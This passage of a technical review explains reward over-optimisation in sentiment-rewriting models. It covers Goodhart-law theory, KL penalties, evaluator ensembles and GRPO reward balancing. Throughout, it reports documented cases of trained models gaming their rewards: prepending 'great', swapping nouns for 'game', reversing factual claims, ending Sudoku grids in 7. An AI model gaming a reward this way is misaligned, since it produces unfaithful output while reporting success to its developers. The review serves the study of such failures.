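The soup sentence gives a small version of the same curve. Suppose a model returns E 60% of the time, A 37% of the time, and B, C and D 1% of the time each, and a developer uses best-of-n sampling with equal weights on sentiment and meaning. At first, the extra draws mostly replace A, the unchanged complaint, with E, whose chance of being selected rises from 60% with one draw to 90% with four. But B and C both score higher than E, and with 100 draws at least one of them will probably appear, so E's chance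 of being selected falls to 13%. The average proxy score rises throughout, and someone who tested the system with four draws would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Better proxies delayed the decline in the OpenAI experiments. β fell as the proxy model grew, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. When a larger model produced the answers, it gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise noticeably more. The main limitation is that a model produced the gold score, so the experiments did not cover mistakes in the human judgements behind real rewards.

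Those experiments date from 2022, and later work has explained part of the pattern. To keep a model close to its starting point, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence. The best possible model under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the output's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. An error in the reward therefore has an exponential effect on an output's weight before rescaling. If B's reward is 0.4 too high, the error multiplies that weight by about 55 when λ is 0.1, and by almost 3,000 when λ is 0.05.

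*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the general result that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the proxy's error and with 1/λ. The paper also calculates the highest reward attainable for a given KL divergence in safety and summarisation tasks. Best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while common training methods, including GRPO, fell well short. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve a model and to over-optimise it.

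A stronger penalty limits both the damage and the improvement. In the OpenAI experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. For the diner, that could mean more rewrites that copy the original complaint and fewer sarcastic ones.

### Why rare, large errors matter most

A proxy with errors need not lead to a decline at all. If true quality X and the error Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, each additional point on the proxy predicts

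Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

additional points of quality. With equal variances, half of any gain is real. The gain is smaller than the proxy suggests, but quality never falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore attributes the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which the proxy was accurate.

Whether the weak or the strong law of El-Mhamdi and Hoang applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning the frequency of very large errors. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of it, and ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M. The results differ sharply:

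- If the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly among the top options, and choosing a higher M still helps.
- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail, the goal improves up to a point and then stays level. This is the weak law.
- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors far more common, the goal first improves and then falls back towards its value without any optimisation. This is the strong law.

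An option can get a top score by being good or by having a large error in its favour. When huge errors are fairly common, they produce nearly all of the highest scores. If exceptionally good options are more common than equally large errors, nearly all of the highest scores come from good options, and the measure remains an excellent guide.

A high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors implies that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 becomes unreliable once a developer selects less than about the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under their corresponding rule for normal errors, a developer could use the measure with a correlation of 0.99 to select roughly the best option in 50 billion.

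These theorems do not transfer directly to sentiment and meaning scores, because they concern errors without an upper limit. Both scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1. It still matters which rewrites score highest. If faithful rewrites rarely score above 0.8 and a few sarcastic ones score 0.9, a strong enough search will find the sarcastic ones, however accurate the scores are on average.

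Independence is also doubtful, because B gets such a large error by being a bad rewrite that resembles a good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the worst options have the thickest error tails, and optimisation makes the goal worse without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* studies such dependence in more detail. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the dependence does little harm, and the goal keeps improving. But in another example, where large errors occur with low values of the goal, optimising the measure drives the goal towards zero. The decline is faster when the error has a thinner tail, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest. Developers therefore need to know which rewrites receive large errors, as well as how common those errors are.

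The tail of the error distribution also determines whether a KL penalty can help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors have a heavy tail, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. With light tails, loosening the penalty can still produce very good policies. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not test pairs of sentiment and meaning scores.

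### What a second score fixes and what it leaves open

Adding a meaning score to a sentiment score removes outputs that do well on one and badly on the other. It eliminates D at any weight on sentiment below 0.97. B survives because its sentiment score is wrong and its meaning score is high, even though the meaning score is defensible, since B does preserve the literal complaint. C survives because its meaning score is wrong and its sentiment score is right. One serious error in either score is therefore enough to game the pair if the other score stays high.

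The two scores may also share a weakness. A classifier that responds to "great" and a similarity measure that counts shared words both depend mostly on individual words rather than on how they combine. B benefits from this on both measures. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general problem as compression, in which a simple score has to give many different outputs the same value and training can move a model towards whichever of them is easiest to produce. A second score separates some of those outputs, but not the ones that get the same value on both.

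Another option is to use several scores for the same quality, such as two sentiment classifiers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what averaging them achieves. They split each error into a part c that all the scoring models share and a part u that is specific to one of them. With J models whose specific errors are independent, the variance of the average error is

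Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. Averaging two classifiers with equally large errors halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only a tenth if the correlation is 0.8.

Averaging two classifiers' scores may not correct an error that only one of them makes. Suppose a second classifier detects the sarcasm in B and gives it 0.10, but agrees with the first on the other rewrites. B's average sentiment score is then 0.50, which still beats E's 0.45. Taking the lower of the two scores would put B well behind E on sentiment, but C would still win at most weights because both classifiers correctly score it as positive, so only a better meaning score can stop C from winning.

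Afrin and Shihab also derive an upper bound on how much quality a search can lose by trusting the average score. If errors have light tails, the expected shortfall from the best of K candidates is at most 2√(2v log K), where v describes the spread of the average error. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 only doubles this bound. Adding similar classifiers does little to lower the bound, because their shared errors keep v large.

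Experiments on other tasks are consistent with this analysis. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, especially when the models differed from the start of pretraining, but some forms of hacking persisted because every model in the group made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators improved at school mathematics for a while. Late in training, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, much as it had with a single evaluator. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a large enough group of reward models approaches the true reward if their errors are unbiased, but that hacking persists if they share errors.

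Shared errors are also hard to detect, because comparing scores reveals only the errors that are not shared. If two classifiers both give B 0.90, either B is pleasant to read or both are wrong by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases cannot be distinguished from the scores alone without further assumptions. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as ratings from readers, but noise in a single set of ratings looks exactly like an error that all the classifiers share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend comparing the scores with two outside measures whose own errors are unrelated, ideally because they work in different ways.

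## Training experiments: how models raised the sentiment score without a faithful rewrite

One way to find the errors in a pair of scores is to train a model on them and read what it writes. Researchers have done this for sentiment transfer since at least 2018, and some described the outputs in enough detail to show where the reward was wrong. Their models were small by current standards. The largest in the main experiments dates from 2020 and had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The results are therefore better evidence of which shortcuts exist than of how often current writing assistants take them.

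### Sentiment as the only reward

Anand and Getzen (2024), in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, rewarded a model only for positive sentiment. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after further training on 50,000 film reviews. The model continued prompts, and a fixed classifier scored how positive each continuation was. They then trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. On prompts held back from training, the average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

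A very small change to a model's weights can shift its tone a lot. After training, almost all of the model's weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values. The components that promote words such as "useless" and "worthless" also looked the same as before, although the model used negative words less.

The experiment had no source text to preserve, and Anand and Getzen did not measure content. An informal account from OpenAI suggests what can happen to content under this kind of training. Researchers there accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a score for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt, probably because the score rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. Most of the stories reached the wedding by a plausible route, but at least one broke off and started again with an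 unrelated wedding. In the diner example, the equivalent is D, "I love this place!"

### Early rewards for sentiment and meaning together

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation*, added a meaning score after finding that two earlier systems mostly ignored their input. One was the system of Shen and colleagues, which turned "I would strongly advise against using this company" into a sentence about loving "this place". Xu and colleagues trained one network to delete the emotional words from a sentence and another to write the sentence out again with the requested sentiment. A reward taught the first network which words to delete. With S for the classifier's confidence in the requested sentiment and M for the BLEU overlap with the source, it was

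R = (1 + β²) · M · S / (β² · M + S), with β = 0.5.

This is a weighted harmonic mean, equivalent to 1/R = 0.8/M + 0.2/S, in which the meaning score has four times the weight of the sentiment score. The extra weight would not have helped the diner, because on the invented scores for the soup sentence, the formula gives 0.94 to B, the sarcastic complaint, and 0.66 to E, the gentle one.

The new system kept far more of the source than its predecessors but changed the sentiment less often. On Yelp reviews, a separate classifier found the requested sentiment in 80.0% of its rewrites, compared with 93.2% for Shen's system. Its BLEU score was 22.5 out of 100, compared with 1.2 for Shen's. Human raters found smaller differences in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the new system 6.99 for sentiment and 5.08 for meaning, and Shen's system 7.67 and 3.87.

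Xu and colleagues say that their system keeps the content unchanged, but their examples contradict this. The system rewrote "The service was nearly non-existent and extremely rude" as "The service was served and completely fresh". When turning positive text negative, it changed a place that was "very clean" to "very small", which is a new claim rather than the opposite of the original. The reward does not measure whether the replacements make sense.

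The version of the system without preliminary training did much worse, reaching the requested sentiment in 85.7% of rewrites but with a BLEU of only 1.1. The formula gives such outputs a reward of only about 0.01, so the high sentiment score does not appear to come from gaming the reward. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the random starting weights, which left the two networks unable to train each other. A harmonic mean also provides little training signal when all of a model's outputs score near zero.

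Gong, Bhat and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, used a weighted sum with a third term for fluency:

R = 1.0 · S + 0.5 · M + 0.5 · F.

Here M is the negative of a distance between the word embeddings of the two sentences, and F is the average log probability of the words under a language model. They chose the weights "heuristically". The weights do not show how much each goal counts, because S lies between 0 and 1 while the other two terms are negative numbers on different scales.

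Gong and colleagues also found that a classifier trained only in advance was not enough to produce sentences in the target style, so they kept training it during the experiment to tell the model's sentences from human-written ones. Human raters found the requested sentiment in 90% of the final system's negative-to-positive rewrites and rated meaning preservation 5.19 out of 6. Still, in one poor published example, a complaint about crap fries, hard buns and a burger that "tasted like crap" became "Love you fries, burgers , always fun burger , authentic !"

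Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, trained two models together, one for each direction. They combined the sentiment and meaning scores with the same harmonic mean as Xu and colleagues, again with β = 0.5, but defined the meaning score, M, as the probability that the second model reproduces the original sentence from the rewrite. This is meant to reward rewrites that keep enough of the content for the second model to recover it.

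They alternated this reward training with ordinary imitation, in which each model learned from sentence pairs the other had generated. Human ratings of the Yelp rewrites, out of 5, show what each part contributed. Raters counted a rewrite as successful if it got at least 4 for each of sentiment, meaning and fluency.

| Training | Sentiment | Meaning | Fluency | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
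| Imitation only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |

Training on the reward alone gave the best sentiment score and the worst scores for meaning and fluency. As an example of what this encouraged, Luo and colleagues describe a review complaining of "really slow and lazy service" that was rewritten to praise "really great and great service". They report that such a sentence earns a high reward for both sentiment and content. But "great and great" describes neither the speed of the service nor the effort behind it. Adding imitation lowered the sentiment score by 0.18 points and improved everything else, so much of the damage from training on the reward alone was avoidable.

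### Rewards for individual words

All three of these systems scored whole sentences, so the training algorithm had to infer which words earned the reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) scored each word separately and added the results with weights of 2.0 for sentiment, 1.0 for content and 0.5 for fluency. The words that most influenced the sentiment classifier received the sentiment reward, and the remaining words received the content reward if they matched nearby words in the source.

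This design avoids penalising a system for changing the words it is supposed to change, but it also means that the content reward doesn't cover the words that carry the opinion. In one published example, "they tried to take advantage of me because i am young" became "they take great care of me because i am young". The rewrite keeps the writer's youth as the reason but turns an accusation of exploitation into praise, the same kind of reversal as in C.

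Raters judged 63% of this system's Yelp rewrites successful, compared with 42% for Luo and colleagues' system, 15% for Gong and colleagues' system and 81% for rewrites by people. But Gong's system received high ratings in its original study, and this discrepancy is a reason not to compare human ratings across studies.

Upadhyay and colleagues also applied their reward to models with different starting points. For a model that had learned only to copy its input, reward training raised the human rating for sentiment from 0.71 to 3.27 but lowered the rating for meaning from 4.61 to 3.46, and only 14% of its rewrites succeeded. The best starting model could already rewrite sentences fairly well, and the same reward raised both its ratings, from 4.03 to 4.60 for sentiment and from 3.98 to 4.68 for meaning. A fall in the meaning score during training can therefore come from the model's starting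 point rather than from a conflict between the two goals.

### Four rewards and two ways around them

The clearest record of gaming in this field comes from Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*. They used the largest version of GPT-2 and trained it in two stages. In the first, the model learned to change the sentiment of a sentence and to recover the original from the result. In the second, they trained it on four rewards:

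- The sentiment reward is log p, where p is the probability that a classifier assigns to the requested sentiment.
- The content reward, m, is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the source and the rewrite, with a penalty for differences in length.
- The fluency reward, f, is the perplexity of the source minus that of the rewrite, since lower perplexity is better.
- The naturalness reward is log n, where n is the probability that another classifier, the discriminator, assigns to the rewrite being a real review. The discriminator keeps learning from the model's latest outputs.

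On Yelp the combined reward was

R = 2 · log p + 20 · m + 2 · f + 0.5 · log n,

plus a small term for reproducing a sentence when no change of sentiment was requested. The content weight of 20 looks dominant, but m varies only within a narrow range, while log p can change by several points when the classifier changes its verdict.

#### A strong word at the front

Liu and colleagues first trained a version for Yelp without the fluency and naturalness rewards. It put a word with strong sentiment at the start of the sentence and changed little or nothing else, which they call a trivial solution. The sentiment classifier accepted 95.2% of these outputs, but only 58.4% after the researchers deleted the first word of each.

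The published examples of this trick come from a related version that used BLEU as its content reward. Given "this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress", that version returned the same sentence with "great" in front. The final model wrote "this was my best stop". The sentence with "great" added scored higher on both measures of meaning, with a BLEU of 91.2 against 64.8 and an embedding similarity of 95.2 against 81.9.

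A rough calculation shows why training would favour putting "great" in front of the sentence over the better rewrite, which uses "best stop". Suppose the classifier gives the original sentence a 10% probability of being positive and gives each rewrite 95%. The sentiment term then rises by 2 · (log 0.95 − log 0.10), or about 4.5, for both. Adding "great" lowers the content term by 20 · 0.048, or about 1.0, while writing "best stop" lowers it by 20 · 0.181, or about 3.6. Ignoring the length penalty, the rewrite with "great" gains 3.5 points overall and the better one gains only 0.9.

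BLEU makes the problem worse because a change in the middle of a sentence breaks several of the word sequences it matches, while adding a word at the front breaks none. Liu and colleagues saw more of these outputs when they used BLEU as the content reward, even with the other rewards in place.

The better rewrites are not always faithful either. "Best stop" drops the information that the shop was the writer's first. In another source sentence, the writer complains that the restaurant chain Wendy's has for years been "cheap with their drink refills". The gamed rewrite adds "great" but keeps the complaint, with an embedding similarity of 97.5. The final model writes that Wendy's "has been great with their drink refills for years", with a similarity of 84.9. This reads naturally but reverses the writer's factual claim.

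These two outputs correspond to B and C in the soup example, so the repair is clearly an improvement only if the instruction is to flip the sentiment.

#### Swapping the product

In the Amazon reviews, product words provided a different shortcut. The word "game" appeared 7,548 times in negative training reviews and 58 times in positive ones, while "phone" was more than three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. A sentiment classifier trained on these reviews is likely to treat "game" as a sign of negative sentiment and "phone" as a sign of positive sentiment.

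When Liu and colleagues kept this classifier fixed during training, the model began to replace nouns with "game" or "phone". It changed "in the oven" to "in the game" in a review of beef bolognese, and turned a warning about jeans into one about phones. The word "game" appeared in none of 500 positive reviews, but 291 times in the model's rewrites of them. Human rewrites of the same reviews contained it once.

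Li and colleagues had already pointed out this imbalance in the Amazon data, and the experiment shows that a model can exploit it. Unlike the rewrites in the soup example, these change the subject of the review but keep the opinion, so "it turned out wonderfully" remained in a rewrite that was supposed to be negative.

Liu and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same reviews using BERT, a larger and more capable network, but this did not solve the problem. The second classifier accepted 70.4% of the gamed rewrites, compared with 57.6% of those from the repaired model and 51.3% of those written by people. Both classifiers had learned from the same flawed data, so they shared the error that the model exploited.

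### The repairs and what they achieved

For Yelp, the fix was to add the fluency and naturalness rewards. The fluency reward was not enough alone because one odd word at the start of a sentence barely changes its overall perplexity. The discriminator easily detected the pattern because real reviews rarely begin that way. After the fix, deleting the first word lowered the sentiment score only from 94.2% to 88.2%.

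For the Amazon data, Liu and colleagues kept updating the sentiment classifier during training, much as Gong and colleagues had done. The count of "game" in the 500 rewrites fell from 291 to 26. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested two earlier systems by other researchers, which produced the word 55 and 69 times. These systems also relied on a fixed classifier or on word frequencies, and neither was designed to fail.

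The automatic scores give little sign of which versions are better:

| Output | Yelp: requested sentiment | Yelp: BLEU against human rewrites | Amazon: requested sentiment | Amazon: BLEU against human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source copied unchanged | 4.1% | 22.5 | 21.1% | 40.0 |
| Gamed version | 95.2% | 20.7 | 83.2% | 29.0 |
| Repaired version | 94.2% | 20.7 | 62.2% | 30.1 |
| Written by people | 70.7% | – | 43.0% | – |

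On Yelp, the gamed and repaired versions have the same BLEU, and the gamed version has a slightly better sentiment score. On Amazon, the repair lowered the sentiment score by 21 points. A developer who looked only at BLEU and sentiment would probably have released the gamed models. Copying the source gets the highest BLEU on both datasets.

Raters in the study by Li and colleagues thought that human rewrites of the Yelp sentences changed the sentiment well, yet the classifier in the table marks only 70.7% of them as successful. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern, with 74.0% for human rewrites and 96.0% for a system that returned a similar review of the opposite sentiment. They suggest that people often change only a few words, and that classifiers can misjudge such small edits. A model that scores well above people has probably learned some of the classifier's mistakes, as in the example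 from Jin and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues then asked people to compare the repaired model with earlier systems on 100 sentences from each dataset, scoring sentiment and meaning from 1 to 3. On Amazon, the repaired model got 2.09 for sentiment and 2.10 for meaning, while an earlier system called Tag&Gen got 1.98 and 1.95. The classifier had ranked the two systems in the opposite order for sentiment, accepting 79.9% of Tag&Gen's rewrites and 62.2% of the repaired model's. On Yelp, the repaired model tied with the best earlier system for sentiment at 2.42 and scored slightly higher on meaning, 2.04 to 2.02.

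These ratings support the repaired model, but they do not measure the harm from gaming, because the raters did not score the gamed versions. The repairs also depended on human judgement, because Liu and colleagues read samples of the output when they set the weights. They had found that some other settings gave higher automatic scores without giving better rewrites.

### How training magnifies a small error

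A classifier can be right about nearly every sentence in a test and still be a poor reward. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. Their model received the first part of a completed grid as a sequence of numbers and had to write the rest.

The researchers trained the reward classifier on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. They deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, 0.05% of the data, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The classifier classified 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 of the invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried.

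The model soon learned to exploit the flaw through reinforcement learning. About 85% of its outputs ended in 7, and its average reward rose above 0.8. That should have meant that more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the share stayed below 15% throughout training. A model that only imitated the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

The classifier's 99.3% accuracy was measured on test grids, where invalid grids ending in 7 were extremely rare. Training changes which grids the model writes. If these invalid grids get the same reward as valid ones and are easier to produce, the model writes more of them, and the classifier's rare error becomes common. Training made the word "game" common in the same way. It was absent from the 500 positive reviews but appeared in a large share of their rewrites.

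Pang and colleagues distinguish three sources of such errors. One, besides wrong labels, is a harmless feature that happens to accompany good examples. They trained a translation model on a reward learned from experts' marking of mistakes in translations. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, and the model ended up putting an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. In another run it overused the word "conduct", producing phrases such as "conduct the evidence". The associations of "game" and "phone" with sentiment are the same kind of error.

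Finally, a model may produce text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser using a classifier of factual accuracy as the reward. The classifier's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words), but more than 90% of the trained summariser's outputs had at most two. Putting "great" in front of an otherwise unchanged complaint is probably another example, since few real reviews look like that.

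The Sudoku flaw was artificial, and Pang and colleagues say they aimed to show that reward gaming exists, not that it always happens. The translation examples are more worrying in one respect, because they arose from ordinary data and despite a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Banning the ellipsis might not have helped. The researchers expect a model would then find other features, possibly ones harder to recognise.

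### Reward training for positive reframing

The experiments so far used data without correct answers. Positive reframing has correct answers to train on, because Ziems and colleagues collected reframes written by people. Jia and colleagues used these to train two small models, T5 and BART, on a weighted sum of three losses, for sentiment (weight 1), content (0.2) and imitating the human reframes (1). Their content reward was BLEU against the human reframe rather than the source, so a model earned credit for reproducing the changes a person had made as well as what the person had kept.

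Jia and colleagues' results do not clearly support their conclusion that the content reward hinders the change of tone and the sentiment reward hinders the preservation of content. In three of the four comparisons below, each reward helped the other's goal. Removing the sentiment reward lowered BLEU for both models, from 9.9 to 9.4 for T5 and from 11.4 to 10.8 for BART. Removing the content reward reduced the average change in sentiment for T5, from 0.43 to 0.37, but increased it slightly for BART, from 0.36 to 0.38.

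Human ratings also showed no conflict between meaning and positivity when the finished system was compared with the models that Ziems and colleagues had trained. For T5, the average rating for meaning rose from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5 and that for positivity from 3.89 to 4.22. For BART, meaning rose from 4.23 to 4.42 and positivity hardly changed. The rewards may not explain much of the improvement, since the system also generated several candidates and chose among them by similarity, fluency and use of the intended strategy. Removing this selection step lowered BLEU by about 2 points in both models, more than removing either reward did.

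Imitation may explain why the system shows no obvious gaming. The summed loss penalised outputs that people would be unlikely to write. The alternating method of Luo and colleagues also did this, but less directly. However, the raters read only 50 outputs from each model, so they could have missed a rare shortcut.

### Larger and more recent models

It is unclear whether larger models exploit such rewards more or less than smaller ones. Pang and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that more capable agents, in tasks such as traffic control, were better at exploiting a flawed reward and got worse results on the true objective. In the OpenAI experiments on over-optimisation, however, larger models did not over-optimise noticeably more than smaller ones.

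Model size probably affects some rewriting shortcuts more than others. Current models rarely write anything as clumsy as "great this was my first stop", and a discriminator or fluency reward would discourage it further. The false claim about Wendy's refills is already fluent, so better grammar or a more natural style would not remove it, and neither would any reward that treats "cheap" and "great" as interchangeable in that sentence.

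Recent systems still use rewards of the same general form. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains models to write stories in the style of particular authors, rewarding a weighted sum of style (0.6), content (0.3) and completeness (0.1). *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) applies PPO to rewriting and rewards the strength of a style, for example "very positive" rather than "positive". It scores both the whole sentence and the word choice.

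*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports the same problem in training a speech model to read lines in character. Over-optimising for style often damaged the words, while rewarding only accurate words tended to produce flat speech. The training method therefore set the reward to zero whenever a transcript of the speech contained too many errors, to prevent what the paper calls "expressive gibberish". That check works because the correct words are known in advance. A rewrite has no predetermined wording to check against, and a test for gibberish would miss a fluent sentence that reversed the facts.

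## Training experiments: ways to stop one score from overriding another

When one score rises at the expense of another, a developer can balance the scores so that each has a reasonable influence on training, or repair a score that rates bad outputs too highly. Liu, Neubig and Wieting took the second approach when they retrained their sentiment classifier and added a reward for naturalness. Several methods published since 2025 balance the scores, and most of them modify GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common way of training language models on rewards.

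### How GRPO turns several rewards into one advantage

GRPO generates several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Older methods such as PPO train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that GRPO saves memory by replacing the critic with the comparison within the group.

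When there are several rewards, GRPO first adds them into a total R. The advantage of an output o is then

A(o) = (R(o) − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage determines by how much.

Suppose a group consists of the five soup rewrites, with the same invented scores as before, and each rewrite's reward is its sentiment score plus its meaning score. The rewards have a mean of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

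| Rewrite | Sentiment | Meaning | Total | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each score is scaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unchanged | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | −1.15 | −0.80 |
| B: sarcastic | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| C: false | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.77 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| D: off topic | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.19 | −0.64 | −1.04 |
| E: gentle | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.20 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

GRPO would make the sarcastic and false rewrites more common. It would make E rarer, although E is the one the diner should send.

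### Why the more variable reward dominates

A meaning score that gave every output 0.9 would have no effect on the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. What matters is how much a score varies within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, made this exact. They proved that the correlation between one reward Rᵢ and the advantage is

corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ),

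where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. The proof is short. Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ leave correlations unchanged, so a reward's correlation with the advantage equals its correlation with the total. Its covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other rewards.

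Take an invented group in which sentiment has a standard deviation of 0.4, meaning has one of 0.1, and the correlation between them is −0.5. Their covariance is −0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = −0.02. The total has a variance of 0.16 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.13, and therefore a standard deviation of about 0.36. The correlations with the advantage are

- (0.16 − 0.02) / (0.36 × 0.4) ≈ 0.97 for sentiment, and
- (0.01 − 0.02) / (0.36 × 0.1) ≈ −0.28 for meaning.

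The negative sign means that outputs preserving less of the source tend to get higher advantages. Training therefore reduces meaning preservation, even though the developer added the meaning score to protect it and gave that score the same weight as sentiment.

Training pushes the meaning score down only if the two scores conflict and sentiment varies more than meaning. If the scores were uncorrelated, the meaning score would have a weak but positive correlation of 0.24 with the advantage. At a correlation of −0.5 between the scores, training lowers meaning whenever sentiment varies more than twice as much. That difference seems plausible in rewriting, because a classifier's sentiment score can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across edits that all remain fairly similar to the original sentence.

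MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, scales each reward separately before adding them:

A(o) = Σᵢ (Rᵢ(o) − meanᵢ) / σᵢ.

In the invented group, both scaled scores have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, so their sum also has a variance of 1. Each score then has a correlation of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with the advantage. This is equivalent to giving meaning four times the weight of sentiment, except that MO-GRPO recalculates the weights for every group. The theorems assume unlimited outputs per prompt, but the main experiments used eight.

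If the meaning scores in a group differ by only 0.002, the differences may be mostly noise, yet MO-GRPO gives them as much influence as large differences in sentiment. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can cause problems when some goals matter more than others or some reward models are less reliable. They suggest adding weights after the scaling, so a developer has to choose weights again.

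Separate scaling also does little for the soup sentence (last column of the table). D drops to the bottom and E improves slightly, but B and C still have the only positive advantages. As before, no choice of weights can rank E above B, because balancing changes how much each score counts but not the scores themselves.

### When readability overrode accuracy in translation

Ichihara and colleagues tested their method by training three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured readability, and the other, BLEURT, measured translation accuracy. Readability is analogous to sentiment here because a model can raise it by discarding content. On the test data, the readability scores varied 2 to 3.5 times as much as the accuracy scores.

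OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training, for both accuracy and readability. A win rate of 50% means no preference.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
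| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

When trained with plain GRPO to translate into Japanese, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One source sentence said that technology had changed people's lives and that many now worked from home. Llama returned a simpler English sentence that left out working from home, and this output scored 0.99 for readability. After MO-GRPO training, Llama translated the sentence into Japanese, although its phrase for working from home was clumsy.

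Plain GRPO reduced Sarashina's accuracy by almost as much as Llama's, but here the judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 66% of the time. A fall in one score therefore does not prove harm. The judge may have favoured simpler wording despite a small loss of accuracy, which would be a real trade-off, or BLEURT may have penalised simplifications that the instruction asked for, much as similarity scores penalise a requested change of sentiment. The results do not show which explanation is right. The win rate was higher still with MO-GRPO.

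The Qwen results are harder to explain because MO-GRPO hardly changed either score but produced the highest win rate in the table. The two rewards mostly failed to measure whatever led the judge to favour those translations. The judge was a language model, and Ichihara and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

Plain GRPO damaged Sarashina's accuracy more when it compared more outputs per prompt. Increasing the number of outputs from two to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64. Among larger models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen showed no clear conflict between the two scores, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama lost only 0.02 in accuracy.

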